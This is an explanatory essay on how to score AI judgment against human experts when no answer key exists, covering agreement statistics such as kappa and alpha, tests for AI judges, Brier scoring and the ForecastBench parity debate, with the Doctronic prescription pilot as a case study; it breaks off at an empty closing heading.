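# Scoring AI judgment against human judgment when the AI helps decide who was right

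## What is being scored, and why the answer key is the difficulty

Researchers compare an AI's judgment with human experts' by giving both the same decisions and counting how often each gets them right. This is simple when a list of right answers exists. Much of experts' work has no such list, so someone has to draw one up, often now with help from an AI, which is sometimes the same AI being tested.

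Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether a patient who has written in needs to be seen the same day, whether a job applicant should get an interview, or whether a proposed experiment is worth running. An AI and an experienced staff member answer each question without seeing the other's answer. They agree on 820 and disagree on 180.

The 820 cases on which the AI and the expert agree can't be used to determine which has better judgment. In each case they are both right or both wrong, so these cases add equally to both scores. In each of the other 180, exactly one of them is right, assuming the question has a right answer, which is doubtful for some decisions. The whole gap between the scores therefore comes from these 180 cases, and the AI could finish anywhere from 18 percentage points ahead of the expert to 18 points behind. The hospital has no result until someone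 or something decides which of the two was right in each of these cases.

### The terms

A *judgment call* is a decision on which competent people can differ because the evidence does not dictate one answer. Whether a patient with two days of mild chest tightness should come in today is a judgment call, but whether the patient's potassium is above the laboratory's limit is not. A *function* is a distinct kind of work that needs judgment, and the hospital's log mixes three: triage, hiring and choosing experiments. If an AI is very good at triage but poor at hiring, its score over all 1,000 decisions depends partly on how many of each the hospital happened to log.

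A *dispute* is a case on which the AI and the expert gave different answers, and there are 180 here. *Agreement* is how often two judges give the same answer, right or wrong, which here is 82%. Some of those matches would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for them. *Accuracy* is how often a judge gives the right answer. The hospital knows the agreement as soon as the log closes, but it does not yet know how accurate the AI or the expert is.

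Scoring an AI against an expert requires an *answer key*, the set of verdicts against which both are scored, and a *resolver*, whoever or whatever supplies those verdicts. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, asks how anyone could show that an AI decides legal cases more accurately than a human judge, and starts with baseball, which has an unusually good answer key and resolver. A radar system tracks each pitch through a computer-generated strike zone, and Major League Baseball grades its umpires against that system. The radar is the resolver and its calls are the answer key. By this measure, human umpires get about 8% of ball-and-strike calls wrong. Even opponents of robot umpires concede that the robots are more accurate.

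But the answer key still depends on how the league defines a strike. Under the written rule, a pitch that only clips the bottom of the zone's front edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, which, as Hasday notes, fits what players and fans expect. Those calls are mistakes if the league scores by the rulebook and correct if it scores by custom, and tracking the ball to within a fraction of an inch doesn't settle which standard to use. The robot umpire's calls are also both what is being scored and the answer key. This does little harm while everyone accepts the tracking, but it would do a lot if they stopped.

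Most judgment calls have no equivalent of the radar. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* says the field assumed for years that every item had one right label, and adds that even where a single truth exists, it may be impossible to measure.

The last term, *convergence*, is the claim that the AI's judgment differs from the experts' by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The claim can be about accuracy, as when the hospital decides, before anyone opens the log, to treat the AI as the experts' equal if its accuracy comes within two points of theirs. It can also be about agreement, for instance that the AI matches an expert almost as often as a second expert would. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) uses a similar measure, comparing the agreement between models and physicians with the agreement among physicians. An AI can pass one test and fail the other,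 so anyone claiming convergence needs to specify which kind they mean.

The hospital's 180 disputes could be settled by later events (for example, a patient sent home on Monday has a heart attack on Thursday), mechanical checks such as a laboratory test, a panel of people, another AI, or the same AI that gave one of the two disputed answers. A language model that grades, compares or settles answers is called an AI judge.

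### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that an AI has become as good as the experts may mean any of these:

1. The AI agrees with experts.
2. The AI is right as often as experts.
3. The AI can be trusted to decide alone.

The hospital's log, as it stands, supports only the claim about agreement. An AI that copied the expert's every habit would score 100% on agreement and make all the same mistakes. An AI with better judgment would have to disagree with the expert in some cases, and those cases would lower its agreement score. Whether the AI can decide alone is a separate question, because it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone would catch it.

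In practice the three overlap, as a well-documented case from the medical company Doctronic shows. Its AI health assistant questions patients by chat and writes up a diagnosis and a plan. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company's own research group, compared the AI's notes from 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in March 2025 with those of the clinician who then saw the patient by video. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether the two matched. It found the same leading diagnosis in 405 visits (81%) and compatible treatment plans in 496 (99.2%).

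Those figures measure agreement, and they are probably too high because the clinicians had received the AI's notes before they saw the patient. To assess accuracy, the company needed someone to resolve the disagreements. It used one physician, who reviewed the 97 visits in which GPT-4 had found no match (405 and 97 make 502, a small discrepancy in the paper). The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In another 36, the two diagnoses were the same and GPT-4 had missed it, usually because the clinician had written a vaguer diagnosis, such as "viral infection" where the AI had "viral pharyngitis". In the remaining 17, the physician could not tell who was right.

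Only 44 of the 500 visits produced a winner, and the AI won most of them. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the AI's notes had a uniform style that the physician recognised after a few pairs. The design also had no step for checking whether the 405 shared diagnoses were correct. In their abstract, Hayat and colleagues group the 17 undecided cases with the 36 matches, describe all of them as equivalent, and conclude that the AI matches practising clinicians and sometimes exceeds them.

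Doctronic then used these numbers in a proposal to let its AI renew existing prescriptions, which appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The proposal cites the 81%, the 99.2% and the 36.1% of disputes decided in the AI's favor, but leaves out the 9.3% decided in the clinician's favor. It also uses results from diagnosing new complaints in urgent care to support a different task, deciding whether someone should stay on a drug such as a blood-pressure pill. The company itself presents renewals as the lower-risk task.

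Under the proposal, human review shrinks in stages. Physicians check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, then every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy for the next 1,000, and from then on 5–10% of renewals a month. One benchmark is the "physician concordance rate", which measures how often the AI's decisions match those of physicians. An AI judge also reviews all patient interactions. The agreement calls for other evidence as well, including complaints and any harm to patients that the company learns of.

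Early results show how much an AI's score can depend on who resolves disagreements. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information instead of approving. Counting every renewal that either physician found appropriate raises the figure to 97%, though the AI's recommendations were the same. All the reviewers were Doctronic physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic also supplied the risk analyses of the disputed cases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and rated none of the cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request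 at that stage, so the state had not yet accepted the claim that the AI can decide alone.

An experiment on fact-checking gives a fair idea of what would support that claim, because the correct answers were already known. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants classify statements as true or false. The statements came from a database that already held the verdicts. For each statement, an AI gave a probability *x* that it was true. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated at 90% were true. Anyone who follows such an AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The economists compared this with *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people got right after seeing the AI's probability.

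People did worse than the AI's answer where the AI was confident, mostly because they trusted their own impressions too much, and better where it was unsure. The best policy was therefore to let the AI alone decide the cases where it was confident and pass the rest to people. With GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, this clearly beat full automation. When Agarwal and colleagues redid the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent a fair number of cases to people, but the gain over full automation was negligible.

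The case for letting an AI decide alone can thus be strong, and it has become stronger as models improve. But making that case required measuring accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence, which an overall agreement rate does not show. The experiment's measure also counted every error equally. A hospital could not do that, since sending home a patient with a heart attack is far worse than seeing a healthy one. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, accepts that models match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but argues that this does not establish safety or effectiveness in real care, because most of the studies rely on simulated or written-up cases.

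### Why it matters now

Comparisons between AI and experts used to be mostly academic. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that a diagnostic system Microsoft presented in October 2026 was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The next month, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) described a Harvard working paper on feedback for unpublished research papers, a task with no obvious right answer. Both kinds of resolver in that study, an AI judge and former journal editors, preferred the AI's reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases. Regulators are already acting on results like these. Utah has approved three more health pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medication without human review, according to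 *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

In many places, models now do the grading too, mostly for practical reasons. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physician review is expensive and varies from one physician to the next, but warns against treating an AI judge as an unconditional substitute for the truth. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 models that produced 541,000 judgments, cites hundreds of documented deployments that use language models in production. Developers still validate AI judges mainly by raw agreement, so they can confuse agreement with accuracy both when they test the AI and when they test its grader.

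The choice of grader affects the score. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and clinical specialists graded the same blinded answers. They generally agreed on which model was best but ranked the others differently. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, physicians and Google's Gemini both gave an average score of 74% on one set of diagnostic cases, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%.

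Adding more AI judges helps only up to a point, and human graders also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two clinicians assessed whether a medical AI had responded appropriately when it lacked some of the facts. Of the 31 responses that all four AI judges passed, one clinician also passed 84% and the stricter one passed 74%.

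## What agreement with experts can and cannot show

Raw agreement is the easiest comparison to make, but it is high whenever nearly every case has the same answer. Suppose an AI and a doctor each approve or reject 200 prescription renewal requests, most of them routine. They would agree on most requests even if both approved almost everything without reading it. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them approves.

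### Kappa and alpha

The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if both kept their overall approval rates but chose which cases to approve at random.

Suppose the AI and the doctor both approve 160 of the 200 requests and both reject 10. Of the other 30, the AI alone approves 15 and the doctor alone approves 15. They therefore agree on 170 requests, or 85%, and each approves 175, or 87.5%. If they decided independently at that rate, they would both approve 0.875 × 0.875 = 76.6% of the requests and both reject 0.125 × 0.125 = 1.6%, so chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is about 78.1%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

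Now they review 200 difficult requests. They both approve 85, both reject 85, and split on 30 as before. Raw agreement is still 85%, but each now approves half the requests, so chance would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The AI and the doctor disagreed equally often in both batches, but agreeing on the routine batch was much easier, since chance accounts for 78 of the 85 percentage points there. The doctor rejected 25 of the routine requests, and the AI rejected only 10 of those. In the difficult batch, the AI rejected 85 of the 100 requests that the doctor rejected. If the clinic mainly wants the AI to stop the renewals that a doctor would stop, the drop in chance-corrected agreement from 0.70 to 0.31 is a useful warning, and the 85% agreement rate doesn't show it.

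Kappa can also make good agreement look poor. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs to decide which were fit to breed. On the left eyes they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18 because there was only one dog they both rejected. When Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements but changed the other cases to an even mix of approvals and rejections, kappa rose to 0.77.

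Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of joint rejections, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disputes. The vets scored 22% on rejections and 94% on approvals. For the 200 routine prescriptions, the figures are 40% and 91%, which describe the problem better than either the overall agreement of 85% or the kappa of 0.31. Kowalska and colleagues also call the usual verbal scales somewhat arbitrary. A kappa of 0.18 is "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on another. Because kappa depends heavily on the mix of answers, a lower kappa for triage than for hiring might only mean that urgent patients are rarer than good applicants.

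Kappa in its basic form needs exactly two judges who both answered every case. Researchers use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, when there are more judges, when some judges skipped cases, or when the answers have an order. On a scale of 1 to 5, for example, alpha can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. With two judges and no skipped cases, kappa and alpha are nearly equal. For the routine prescriptions, alpha is 0.32.

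### Experts as the yardstick

We can judge an AI's agreement with experts more fairly by comparing it with the experts' agreement with each other. A kappa of 0.31 between an AI and a doctor seems low, but two doctors at the same clinic might also reach only 0.31, in which case the AI disagrees with the doctor no more than another doctor does. This comparison requires at least two experts to judge the same cases without seeing the AI's answers.

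Radiologists needed such a test before AI judges existed. They often want to replace a slow scan with a quicker one, and for many conditions nobody can find out what was really wrong with the patient. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, explain a method called interchangeability testing, which works like this:

1. Several readers interpret the old scans, and the researchers count how often two of them agree.
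2. The researchers then count how often someone reading the new scan agrees with someone reading the old scan of the same patient.
3. They subtract the new-against-old rate from the old-against-old rate. The result is the individual equivalence index.
4. They calculate a confidence interval for the index. If even its unfavourable end falls within a margin that they fixed in advance, the new scan can replace the old one.

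Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, used this to show that a shorter set of spine images could replace the standard set. They counted two readers as agreeing only if both put a finding in the same category, and they calculated the confidence interval by resampling the patients 1,000 times.

The same method can test an AI, with the AI in place of the new scan. If two of the hospital's experts agree on 84% of the log and the AI agrees with an expert on 82%, the index is 2 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, the AI passes if the upper end of the interval is below 5. Passing would show that the AI agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, but not that it is as accurate as they are.

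Choosing the margin is itself a judgment call. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* (2026), a comparison of two X-ray views of children's hips, the researchers agreed among themselves on 3 degrees.

Omoumi and Obuchowski also list flawed shortcuts, all of which appear in studies of AI. One is to treat the old method's results as correct. This usually greatly exaggerates the new method's accuracy, because the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. It also counts the new method as wrong whenever it corrects one of the old method's mistakes. Another is to compare totals, but two methods can find the same number of abnormalities in different patients. Reporting kappa alone is also inadequate, because kappa doesn't measure whether a diagnosis is right.

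### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test of this kind for language models that label or grade things. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases that they and the AI have all judged.

1. Set one person aside.
2. On each case, measure how well the AI's answer matches the remaining people's answers, and do the same for the person set aside. With yes-or-no answers, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer.
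3. Count the share of cases on which the AI matched at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. The AI beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for the lucky wins that come from running several tests.
6. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

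Suppose doctors A and B want to see a patient today, doctor C would wait, and the AI sides with A and B. If we set C aside and score C and the AI against A and B, the AI matches both doctors and C matches neither, so the AI does better on this case. If we set A aside instead, the AI and A tie, because each matches B but not C.

Calderon and colleagues ran six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without example answers in the prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 pairings of model and dataset. All six passed when the task was to guess a restaurant reviewer's star rating, but none passed on two of the three datasets with expert labels. Within one task, judging photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

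The pass mark depends heavily on ε, which Calderon and colleagues include because an AI is much cheaper than a person. They suggest 0.1 against crowd-workers and 0.2 against experts, whose time costs more. An AI can therefore trail an expert by almost 20 percentage points on this measure and still pass. When they varied ε for four of the models, nearly everything passed above 0.3 and failed below 0.05. The test is a sensible way to decide whether to pay for another human label, but a poor basis for saying that an AI judges as well as experts do.

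Like raw agreement, the test can reward a model for mostly giving the most common answer. In one dataset, experts rated how faithful summaries were to the original text and gave the top score 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral, which also gave mostly top scores, passed easily while stronger models failed. Calderon and colleagues concede that a model that always gave the top score would also pass. They offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rarer answers.

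A successor to the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It repeatedly draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the AI's answer, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. Alpha may fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. In simulations with known right answers, this test was better than the original at passing AIs that were more accurate than the humans, with the same error rate.

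Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including some from 2026, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, swapping in the AI raised the panel's agreement, so the AI was closer to the group than a typical member was. On some tasks, though, no model passed. On a dataset about loneliness, the human panel had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in any of the AIs lowered it to 0.61 or less.

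Both teams warn that comparing an AI with human judges is only as reliable as the judges. When the judges barely agree, an AI can pass without matching anything meaningful, and a developer who wants a pass could deliberately pick weak judges. Omar and colleagues found that an AI answering at random begins to pass once human alpha drops below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. Alpha is below 0.2 in several of their datasets, in which people chose between AI-generated images, videos or voices.

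### A Turing test for judges

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the human standard. The researchers, who work at the chipmaker Nvidia, tested 54 models on a narrow task: scoring a chatbot's answer to a question as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Three trained people and every model graded all 1,994 answers.

Models first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. Correlation alone is too lenient, because a grader who always marks 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with the others. So Han and colleagues then put each model in a group with the three people and calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair. The people's kappas with one another averaged about 0.80. A model's *z*-score is its average kappa with the people minus the people's average with one another,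 divided by the standard deviation of the human kappas. Han and colleagues call a model human-like if its *z*-score is between −1 and 1.

Twenty-three models were human-like. Four others scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and count all 27 as top-tier judges. But the cut-off is fragile, because three people make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers. Narrowing the human-like band to half its width would cut the top tier from 27 models to 18.

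A high score is also hard to interpret here. The four super-consistent models included Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, both open models that were far from the frontier by then. OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model failed, with a kappa of 0.72. It may have been a worse grader, or it may have noticed errors in the chatbots' answers that the people missed, or applied the partial-credit rule more strictly. Han and colleagues say their benchmark cannot show whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than people or just ignore subtleties over which people reasonably differ.

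### Why a copy can outscore a perfect judge

The difficulty with GPT-5's score is general. Suppose that experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right (0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%), which is 74.5% of the time. An AI that is always right agrees with an expert only when the expert is right, or 85% of the time. An AI that copies all of an expert's answers, including the errors, agrees with that expert 100% of the time.

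| Judge compared with one expert | Accuracy | Agreement with that expert |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI that is always right | 100% | 85% |
| An AI that copies the expert | 85% | 100% |

Ranking judges by their agreement with experts puts a judge that copies every expert answer, including the mistakes, above one that is always right. If experts are right 85% of the time and an AI agrees with them on 85% of cases, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if the experts were right in every disagreement, to 100%, if the AI was.

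Using several experts doesn't remove the problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge who always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on their test. If three independent experts are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. A judge who reproduces the majority vote agrees with each expert on about 87% of cases, while a judge who is always right agrees with each on only 85%.

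The perfect judge meets the human benchmark in this example because it agrees with each expert on 85% of cases, while the experts agree with each other on 74.5%. This depends on the experts making different mistakes, and doctors who learned from the same textbooks will share some. If more than half of one expert's errors are also the other's, the two agree with each other on more than 85% of cases. The perfect judge then agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other, and it fails if the margin is strict enough.

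Still, agreement is some evidence of accuracy. When errors are independent, an AI's agreement with these experts is 15% plus 0.7 times its accuracy, so a more accurate AI also agrees with them more often. Omar and colleagues could check this on a set of small photographs with known labels, which people labeled correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

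That is a good result, but people who mislabel a blurry photo of a cat probably make their mistakes independently. The worrying mistakes are those that the whole profession makes and the AI has learned from the profession's writing. Omar and colleagues simulated a bias shared by the humans and the AI, and their test still rarely passed an AI that was worse than the humans. But they list shared errors among the things the test cannot detect.

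Calderon and colleagues say that to show an AI is better than people, researchers need known right answers and should set ε to zero. They also caution that an AI can beat the human average without beating most people. If an AI scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the AI beats their average of 60 but only one of the three people.

### What a disagreement proves

When two judges disagree on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can know this without an answer key. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this point. Agreement doesn't show whether the judges are right, because two judges who agree on every question could be right every time, wrong every time, or anything in between.

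Disputes therefore limit how accurate the AI and the expert can both be. In each of the 180 disputes among the hospital's 1,000 decisions, one of them was wrong, so at least one of them made 90 or more errors. Their accuracy rates cannot both exceed 91%. If the hospital requires 95% accuracy from both, it already knows that at least one of them falls short, but not which one.

Sometimes the totals alone show that at least one judge made mistakes. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, judges compare two chatbot answers in each of 25 contests and can pick either answer or call a tie. GPT-4 picked the second answer 18 times, and the researchers who had built the dataset picked it 10 times. They must have differed on at least eight contests, so at least one side got four or more wrong.

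Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using such calculations as alarms. An operator sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off when the judges' answers show that they can't all be meeting it. The alarm requires no knowledge of the subject and no other AI to judge the judges. Corrada-Emmanuel also wants anyone who builds an answer key from experts who disagree to report the highest accuracy those experts could have. In the full dataset behind the example, human experts agreed on about 80% of contests. If two experts agree that often, they cannot both be more than 90% accurate.

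The alarm does not flag any case on which the judges agree, and those cases make up most of the hospital's log. If the AI learned from experts like the one it is compared with, those cases include the mistakes that the AI and the expert share.

### When matching the experts is the right goal

These points count against agreement only if the experts can be wrong, and in some tasks there is little or nothing for them to be wrong about. Omar and colleagues point out that when people rate the quality of a chatbot's answers, there is usually no independent truth to check the ratings against, and human judgment defines the correct label. Similarly, a company that wants its support messages sorted the way its senior staff sort them doesn't need an AI that sorts them by some better principle.

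In such cases agreement is the right target, and the tests above measure it fairly well. But the developer still has to decide whose practice counts. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset of conversations that people of different ages, races, genders and education levels had rated for safety. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool of raters. When a model also had to pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only one did, and the other three failed among Latino raters. In their simulations, models that sided with a large group passed easily, while those that sided with a small group rarely passed.

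Evaluators must also choose whether to score an AI against the experts' shared view or their range of views. An AI that always gives the majority's answer is useful for applying a settled policy, but less useful to an editor or an ethics committee that wants to hear objections. For uses like these, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which an AI fails if it makes a panel agree too much.

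In most of the hospital's decisions, the doctors can all agree and still be wrong. They may all think a patient with chest pain can wait when waiting is unsafe. The AI's agreement with them is therefore a proxy for being right, and the hospital will sometimes find out within days whether the doctors were right.

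## When events supply the verdict: forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments use later events to settle who was right on hundreds of questions at a time. The organisers ask people and AIs how likely a future event is, such as an interest-rate cut by March, record the answers, and wait to see whether it happens. The outcome is the resolver, so no vote is needed and neither the people nor the AIs have any say in the verdict.

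Both sides also make their forecasts before anyone can know the outcome, so an expert can't revise a hunch with hindsight and an AI can't have memorised the result. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that this removes the risk of contamination, which occurs when a test's answers appear in a model's training data.

Forecasting tournaments are one of the cleanest tests of judgment, but someone still has to decide whether what happened counts as a yes. If one of the competing AIs decides, the verdict is no longer independent. Vague wording is also a problem. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put 100 questions to both AI bots and professional forecasters, and had to drop one because it was too ambiguous for a clear verdict.

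### The Brier score

A 70% forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen, so counting right answers is a poor way to score forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

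Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. These are the scores that different forecasts would earn:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score, and this holds for any probability. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

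*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The forecast doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The rest is the penalty for saying *f* instead of *p*, and it is zero only when *f* = *p*. So a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects the best score from saying 70%.

Squaring the gaps gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the organisers averaged the plain gaps instead, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect an average error of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve the score. The Brier score discourages exaggeration less when only first place counts, because a reckless forecaster has a worse average but a better chance of an exceptional score in a single season.

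### How many questions it takes

In the table, the forecaster who says 70% beats the one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, which is much smaller than the effect of luck on any single question. If the event happens, the better forecaster wins by 0.07 (0.16 − 0.09). If it doesn't, the better forecaster loses by 0.13 (0.49 − 0.36). The difference between their scores typically swings by about 0.092 (its standard deviation) from question to question.

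Over *n* questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.092/√*n*, which is roughly how much it typically varies by chance. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they conclude that one forecaster is better. A gap of 0.01 reaches that threshold at about 340 questions. Even with that many, a forecaster who really is better by 0.01 would miss the threshold about half the time. Reaching it four times in five takes about 680 questions.

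The number of questions needed rises steeply as the forecasters get closer in accuracy. Telling a perfect forecaster from one who is off by 20 percentage points takes about 84 questions of this kind, while telling them apart when the error is only 5 points takes more than 1,300. The questions must also be unrelated. Sixteen elections held on the same day and influenced by the same national mood provide less information than sixteen separate events.

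Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts for 16 races. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and Polymarket is a betting site whose prices work as probabilities. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. Those scores assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still too close to call. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters lead either way, but the Alaska result changes each score by more than the original 0.015 gap between them.

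### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The most disputed comparison between AIs and superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025). Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *market questions*, which the organisers take from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One example is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software writes from public data series. One example is whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average.

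The human side is much smaller. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. The benchmark uses their median forecast. AIs have been answering newer questions since then, so the organisers need a way to compare scores on different questions.

Forecasting tournaments compare forecasters who answered different questions by adjusting their scores for difficulty. On a market question, difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 gets −0.02, and a negative score means beating the market. On dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from all the forecasters' results. The resulting comparison between AI and humans can be very indirect. Bastani and colleagues say that GPT-4.5,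 the best AI in their results, had answered no questions in common with the superforecasters, so its standing against them was "fully extrapolated" through other models.

At that point the superforecasters led with a score of 0.081 to AI's 0.101, and a straight-line projection had AI catching up in November 2026. Four months before that date, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers usually reject equality. Systems from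 xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considered this especially significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up large amounts of data and calculate base rates. In early results, 17 AI submissions ranked ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions alone.

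### The frozen baseline

Good Judgment replied within the month with *Not So Fast*. It objects that constantly improving AIs are being compared with forecasts people made in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

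The objection about age is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute raised it first. In its statement, the institute lists the 2024 baseline as a caveat, says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and promises a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It also describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The objection about teamwork is weaker than it looks, because taking the median of 39 forecasts already cancels many individual errors. But a median can't replace a discussion in which one forecaster tells the others something they had missed.

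Good Judgment expects a single new round to update the human baseline without fixing the flaw, and would prefer a continuous contest on questions that real decision-makers have asked. A new round would also face a problem that the old one mostly avoided. De Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A baseline from late 2026 would be fairer to superforecasters as they now work, but it would no longer measure what people can do without AI.

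Some superforecasters had doubts about the benchmark before AI caught up. When the institute surveyed superforecasters for a February 2026 report, their median answer was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes respondents' reasons. One observed that so many AI systems enter that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Others thought that the many questions on weather, sport and finance favoured AI. Good Judgment later complained that even some of the market questions were really data look-ups, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

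### What the market price is worth

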